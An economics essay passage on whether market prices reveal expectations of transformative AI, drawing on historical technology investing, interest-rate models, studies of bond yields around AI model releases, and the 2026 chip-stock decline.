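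Large companies also earn much of their profit abroad, so a Swiss food company's returns need not depend on Swiss growth. CFA Institute (2015) reports that shares in export-dependent countries followed global growth more closely than local growth. This limits what the comparison can show about technology, because a technology that raised growth everywhere at once would leave little difference between countries to measure.

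Siegel's explanation is that investors had already paid for the growth they expected. If investors in 1900 had foreseen Japan's growth, Japanese shares would have been expensive, and buyers would have earned an ordinary return. Ritter finds this less convincing over a whole century than over a few decades. Even if growth was priced correctly, the correlation between growth and returns should be positive, because under the Ramsey rule investors in a fast-growing country with closed capital markets should demand a higher return on everything. Wars, open capital markets and dilution could each have hidden this effect.

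Economic growth and share returns are more closely related over time than across countries. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) finds that real share returns since 1900 have tended to be higher in years when the economy grew faster and inflation was lower. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work by the same three economists showing that a good year for shares tends to come before a good year for the economy, while past growth doesn't predict share returns. Investors therefore seem to foresee the next year's growth fairly well, which is much easier than foreseeing growth over the next thirty years.

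Cornell (2010), in *Economic Growth and Equity Investing*, disputes the idea that growth is irrelevant to investors. He calls the performance of shares "inextricably linked to economic growth", because growth drives profits, and concludes that investors should expect long-run real returns of no more than about 4% a year. This limit applies to shareholders as a whole, so it is compatible with Ritter's finding that the country with the most growth need not give shareholders the best returns.

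### Railroads and other exceptions

Railroads made up 63% of the value of the US stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% now, yet their shares beat the market. According to Credit Suisse, a dollar invested in railroads in 1900 grew to about $63,000 by the end of 2014 with dividends reinvested, while a dollar in the whole market grew to about $39,000, a difference of about half a percentage point a year. Railroads were still ahead at the end of 2025, according to Dimson and colleagues.

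An industry can shrink as a share of the market while its owners do well, because it pays out its profits and other industries issue more new shares. Railroads built few new lines after the First World War, so they needed fewer new shareholders. An investor who put equal sums into railroads and airlines in 1934 would have had about nine times as much from the railroads as from the airlines eighty years later, even though airlines had taken nearly all the railroads' long-distance passengers.

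The date of purchase explains part of the success. By 1900 the receiverships of the 1890s had already wiped out many of the investors who paid to build the lines. Even so, railroad shares trailed the market badly until the early 1970s, as roads and airlines took their customers. Prices fell very low after the Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970. Mergers, deregulation and higher productivity then raised profits. The record therefore shows that shares in an old technology can be a bargain, but it is little evidence of what the original investors earned.

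Shares in general did reasonably well after new technologies arrived. Advisor Perspectives reports that the American, British and German markets returned between 6.1% and 7.4% a year in the 25 years after 1875, when Perez's age of steel and electricity began. Dimson and colleagues estimate that American shares have earned an average real return of 6.6% a year since 1900. Most of those shareholders owned businesses that used new inventions, and they received some of the resulting savings.

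The firms that kept an unusually large part of the gains had few competitors. Alasdair Nairn's history of technology investing, *Engines That Move Markets* (2002), found that the companies that made money for long periods tended to have a monopoly or some other lasting barrier against rivals. Historians estimate that Bell, the American telephone company, earned about 46% a year on its capital while its patents kept others out. After the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and within about a decade Bell's return had fallen to about 8%.

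The large internet companies have relied more on their existing users than on patents to protect their profits. People join a social network because their friends use it, and a search engine learns from its users' clicks, so a new rival starts at a disadvantage. In 2024 Alphabet made a profit of $100 billion on sales of $350 billion, and Meta, which owns Facebook, made $62 billion on sales of $165 billion, margins that few large companies in any industry earn.

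Even these companies leave most of the value with their users. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people money to stop using online services. In 2017 the median Facebook user wanted about $38 to give it up for a month, or roughly $450 a year. Facebook's yearly revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $84, less than a fifth as much, and only part of that was profit. People may ask for more to give up a habit than it is worth to them, so the true gap could be narrower.

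Even when a company earns a large share of the profits from a new technology, people who buy its stock on the market may not do well. Two venture capital firms invested a total of $25 million in Google in 1999, and their stakes were worth about $4 billion at the 2004 listing price. They made about 160 times their money in five years, slightly more than buyers at the listing made in the next 21 years. Nairn concludes that founders, early backers and customers usually gain more from a new technology than stock market investors do.

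### When owners keep the gains

Owners did best when rivals could not easily enter, when the government let them keep their profits, and when the business could grow without selling many new shares. Google met all three conditions. The railways of the 1840s met none of them for long. RCA and the electric utilities of the 1920s had protection against rivals, but the government limited how much they could gain from it.

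Buyers also need a price that doesn't already reflect these advantages, and Cisco's buyers in 2000 did not get one. If every price were right, returns would be ordinary, however important the technology became. Unusually high returns across a whole industry would suggest that investors had underestimated it.

Investors could also foresee a technology's importance and correctly put a low value on the firms that provide it. Suppose investors know that an invention will save £100 billion a year, and that innovators will keep only 2.2% of this, the share Nordhaus estimated, because competition will pass the rest on to the public. At a discount rate of 9%, the savings are worth £1.1 trillion, and the innovators' shares should rise by about £24 billion. A historian who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that investors had missed 98% of the invention's value.

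It is stronger evidence of a mistake if a whole group of shares, chosen in advance, returns less than other investments of similar risk. British railway shares bought in 1845 or in the late 1890s had these lower returns. Even in such cases, investors may have misjudged the timing or the owners' share of the gains, as they did in 1845, rather than the importance of the technology.

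## What the record implies for reading AI timelines from prices

Investors in railways, electricity and the internet were mostly right that the technology mattered but wrong about when it would become profitable. AI timelines are also predictions about timing, so this record affects how much anyone can learn about them from market prices.

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the argument that later became their paper. People who expected transformative AI soon would save less, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them, so long-term real interest rates would be high. But at the end of 2022 a thirty-year American inflation-linked bond yielded only 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades,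 or the bond market was badly wrong.

### From the chance of AI to a bond yield

Chow and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how high rates should be. In the model, consumption grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. Then either everybody dies, with a 15% chance, or growth jumps to 30% a year, with an 85% chance. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1%, the thirty-year real rate is 2.8% if nobody expects transformative AI. The table shows how much the rate rises when people expect it.

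| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

A bond that promises $100 is worth nothing if humanity is extinct. If the economy has grown by 30% a year for a decade, people consume about fourteen times as much, and with θ at 1 an extra $100 is worth about a fourteenth as much to them. Lenders in the model therefore treat transformative AI much like a default, and each 1% yearly chance of it adds roughly one percentage point to the yield. A 50% chance within ten years is about 7% a year, close to the 6.5 points in the table. For the same reason, the predicted rate depends little on whether the AI is dangerous, rising only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the chance of extinction goes from 0% to 100%.

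The thirty-year inflation-linked yield was about 2.5% in 2025, 0.9 points higher than in 2022. If expectations of AI caused the whole rise, investors had come to see a chance of just under 1% a year that transformative AI would arrive, or about 24% over thirty years. But 2.5% is below the 2.8% that the model predicts without any AI, so the yield is also consistent with investors expecting no transformative AI. Heavier government borrowing could also explain the rise. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

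### How much a missing signal is worth

The more likely interest rates would be to rise if transformative AI were near, the more low rates should count as evidence that it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it is near and treats a three-point rise in long-term real rates as a signal. Suppose also that if transformative AI is far off, other causes produce such a rise 5% of the time.

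This example assumes 200 possible worlds, with AI near in 100 and far off in 100. If interest rates rise in 50 of the worlds where AI is near and 5 of the worlds where it is far off, they don't rise in the remaining 50 and 95. The chance that AI is near when rates haven't risen is therefore 50 out of 145, or 34%. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance that rates would have risen if AI was near | Chance that AI is near, given that rates did not rise |
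|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 5% | 50% |

In the last row, rates are no more likely to rise when AI is near than when it is not, so they carry no information. The false-alarm rate matters much less. Raising it from 5% to 20% in the second row changes the answer only from 34% to 38%.

Yields will signal transformative AI only if investors foresee it early enough and their foresight moves yields. If each condition is 70% likely, the chance of a signal is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

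### Which probability the episodes support

Few of the historical episodes help to estimate how much interest rates respond to faster growth. The growth from the industrial revolution and the railways was too small to stand out in British yields, and governments controlled interest rates in Japan, South Korea and China. The two useful episodes are the United States in the 1920s and from 1995 to 2004, when productivity growth rose by a percentage point or more and lenders could respond. Long-term yields fell during the 1920s. In the 1990s the inflation-linked yield rose two or three years after productivity growth did.

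If yields had a 90% chance of signalling a growth acceleration in advance, they would miss both of two accelerations 1% of the time. They would miss both 25% of the time if the chance were 50%, and 64% of the time if it were 20%. Two misses are too few to distinguish a 50% chance from a 20% chance, but they are hard to reconcile with 90%.

The past may be a poor guide because the growth was so much smaller. Earlier accelerations added a point or two a year in countries where lenders could invest freely, whereas Chow and colleagues assume that AI would add 28 points. War or a central bank can hide a one-point effect on yields, but could hardly hide the effects in the lower half of their table. If investors foresaw explosive growth, yields would therefore be far more likely to reflect it than they were in the 1920s. The record gives little reason to doubt that yields would reflect such a forecast,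 but much more reason to doubt that investors can foresee dates.

Buyers of electrical shares in 1882 and internet shares in 1999 expected profits much earlier than they came. If investors usually expect new technology too soon, their failure to expect transformative AI is stronger evidence that it is far off. But those buyers were enthusiasts who had chosen to invest in the new industry. People who lend to governments for thirty years are a different group, and no episode shows them expecting faster growth too early.

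Transformative AI also need not bring explosive growth. The industrial revolution, the yardstick for transformative AI, never raised British growth to anything like 30% a year. If AI raises growth by two points starting in ten years, and real rates move one for one with expected growth (θ = 1), the thirty-year real rate rises by 1.3 points. With the average slope of 0.53 that Chow and colleagues found across countries, it rises by 0.7. The thirty-year yield rose by two points in 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues attributed that mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Low rates are therefore some evidence against explosive growth but almost none against AI on the scale of electricity.

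Modern investors have some advantages over earlier ones. Inflation-linked bonds mean they don't have to guess inflation, and they can read published forecasts of AI, which had no equivalent in 1760. Chow and colleagues also point out that markets can be well informed. When the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while those of companies producing other candidate metals stayed flat, and lithium turned out to be the secret ingredient. But some people already knew about the lithium in 1954, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

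The covid pandemic is a closer comparison, which readers debated in the comments on the 2023 post. Some forum members were warning about the virus in late January 2020, but American shares began to crash only on 20 February. One commenter noted that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China reported ten or more new cases. On that reading, investors reacted quickly to visible spread but had given little weight to forecasts of it. If they treat AI the same way, real rates will rise when faster growth appears in the statistics, as they did in the 1990s.

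The episodes were all chosen because growth sped up, so they can be used to estimate how often yields give advance warning of an acceleration, but not how often they give a false alarm. The early 1980s were one false alarm, since American real rates were very high and growth did not accelerate afterward. The 5% in the calculation is an assumption.

The evidence fits a 20% to 50% chance that prices would signal transformative AI in advance better than it fits a 90% chance. If prices show no signal, someone who began with a 50% probability of short timelines should then lower it to between 34% and 46%.

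### Whether a correct bet would pay

Chow and colleagues argue that investors had a strong incentive to correct any mistake. Private investors owned about $17 trillion of American government bonds with an average duration of four years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would cut their value by about 4%. A three-point rise would cost bondholders about $2 trillion, roughly half of it on bonds with more than ten years to run. Anyone who expected such a rise could have sold borrowed bonds and bought them back for less.

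A trader who correctly foresees transformative AI may profit too late to benefit. Suppose a trader is certain that it will come in ten years and sells bonds short. If yields rise only when AI arrives, the trader will by then be dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. The trade is therefore worthwhile only if other people become convinced well before then. But nobody would want to take it over in the last year, with no time left to enjoy the profit, so nobody would want it the year before either, and so on back to the present. The same reasoning applies to a bubble whose end date is known.

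The trader can still save less and spend more, but one person's spending does not move interest rates. The world saves roughly a quarter of its output, or about $27 trillion a year. To cut that by 5%, 27 million people would each have to save $50,000 less that year. Interest rates may therefore reflect what millions of comfortable savers think about AI, and they could stay low even if the best-informed traders expected transformative AI soon.

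Chow and colleagues suggest that people who expect transformative AI soon could profit by borrowing, even if other investors never come to share their view. Somebody who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and can borrow at a real rate of zero, expects to repay only $5 of every $10. But banks limit loans to what a borrower can repay from ordinary income, so few people can borrow enough to matter. People who think AI will take their jobs without making them rich would want to save more instead.

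The objection is weaker for investors who think that AI will arrive gradually, or that property will still matter afterwards, since they could enjoy their profits. The objection makes a signal from yields less likely, but still possible.

### Models in which AI lowers interest rates

Other economists dispute whether AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The gains go to people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little or lose wages, so they expect to be poorer and save more.

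How expectations of AI affect interest rates depends on what people can do to prepare for it. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth because their wealth will determine how much of the AI they own. This competition pushes interest rates up before AI arrives.

Chow and colleagues accept that unequal gains would dampen the rise in rates, but think critics exaggerate the effect. Prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by their wealth, so a rich minority's wish to spend early would still affect them strongly. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Neither argument applies well to Maresca's 11% figure.

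Economic growth can also take different forms, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out. Growth that comes from new goods gives people less reason to stop saving. If AI produced a treatment that added twenty healthy years to a life, people might save more to afford it.

### Bond yields around AI releases

In a July 2026 paper, Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors respond to AI news by studying American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released new models. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often saw the models early.

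To check whether this was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and measured how yields moved around them. After allowing for the many maturities they tried, they found that chance would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time when they counted fifteen trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time when they counted thirty.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around those first 17. A movement that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. The result remains statistically significant if any single release is left out, but not if certain pairs or groups of three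 are.

The size of the effect is puzzling. In a simple model with risk aversion of 2, the fall in yields at the average release implies that expected consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points a year. The same fall in yields could instead mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such plenty that money stops mattering, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, which Andrews and Farboodi call surprisingly large. Long-term real yields were no lower at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022, so other forces would have had to raise them by about three points over that period to offset the effect.

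It seems odd that investors would take good news about AI as bad news about growth, and several economists offer other explanations. These include Maresca's model and Ricardo Caballero's, in which AI enriches wealthy households that save much of their gains. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the price of insurance against an American default barely changed around the releases counts against this.

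None of these ideas explains why yields did not rise around the releases that disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by 0.5 points on average around the 13 disappointing releases and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Daniel Björkegren, using an earlier version of their method, found that yields rose around releases of models that anybody could download.

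The same kind of evidence has led readers to opposite conclusions. Andrews and Farboodi circulated a version of their paper in 2025 that covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the blog Marginal Revolution answered the title's question, whether markets believe in transformative AI, with "No". The 2026 version concludes that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously. If yields do fall when AI progresses faster than expected, low yields are not evidence against short timelines, and the bottom row of the likelihood table applies.

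### AI shares in late 2026

AI shares rose steeply after 2022, then fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the largest chip companies listed in the United States, fell 12.2%, to 38% below its June high (Richter 2026, *Bloodletting in Semiconductor Stocks*). Of the 30 companies in a large chip fund, 15 had lost more than half their value since their peaks, according to Cingari's *Chip Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020*. On 25 November the index closed at 8,708, which was 24% below its level of 29 October, according to AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*. Nvidia closed that day at $149.30, about 38% below its October record and almost the same price as two years earlier.

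The news behind these movements had little to do with when transformative AI might arrive. Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain* blamed doubts about AI spending and the debts of companies that rent out computing power. On 23 November the index jumped 14% after Jensen Huang unexpectedly returned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the next day it fell almost 8%. Andrews and Farboodi found no reliable movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around AI model releases.

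High share prices do not require explosive growth either. On 5 November Nvidia was worth about $4.4 trillion. At a discount rate of 8%, with payments to shareholders growing by 4% a year, payments of about $176 billion next year would justify that price. That is a little over half a percent of American output, which an economy growing at its usual rate could provide.

Chow and colleagues add that AI share prices can only reflect hopes of safe AI, because extinction would make every share worthless. Investors who thought AI was near and probably fatal would have no reason to bid up AI shares. AI companies may also promise to limit their profits, as OpenAI once did, which would limit the value of their shares.

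*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argued that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, because interest rates and the share prices of AI companies and their suppliers would otherwise be high. By 2026 those share prices were high, but interest rates were not.

On its own, a boom in AI shares is weak evidence of short timelines. Suppose such a boom is 90% likely if transformative AI is near and 60% likely if AI is merely an important technology, like railways, radio and the internet. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that transformative AI was near should then raise that to 60% after seeing a boom. A crash would be even weaker evidence about timelines, since railway and internet shares crashed while the technologies kept spreading.

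### Investment in AI and in railways

Company spending is another sign of what people expect. British railway investment reached 7% to 9% of GDP in 1847. The same share of American output would now be $2.2 trillion to $2.8 trillion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, or about 1.3% of American GDP. Some of that spending served businesses other than AI. Even twice as much spending would be only about a third of the railways' share of GDP.

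AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway track, so their owners need to recover the money sooner. If the whole $400 billion went on equipment that lasts five years, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the equipment would have to earn about $105 billion a year after running costs. Spending on this scale shows that companies expect large revenues within a few years, which is clearer evidence about timing than a share price can provide. But $105 billion is about a third of one percent of American GDP, far less than the revenue that would follow if AI could do most human work.

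Wachter and Wachter (2026), cited by Andrews and Farboodi, use a model of the economy to argue that technology companies' investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. The same reasoning would have produced a forecast of high growth in 1847, when companies were investing a much larger share of national output in railways. The savings to railway users later added about 0.14 percentage points a year to British growth.
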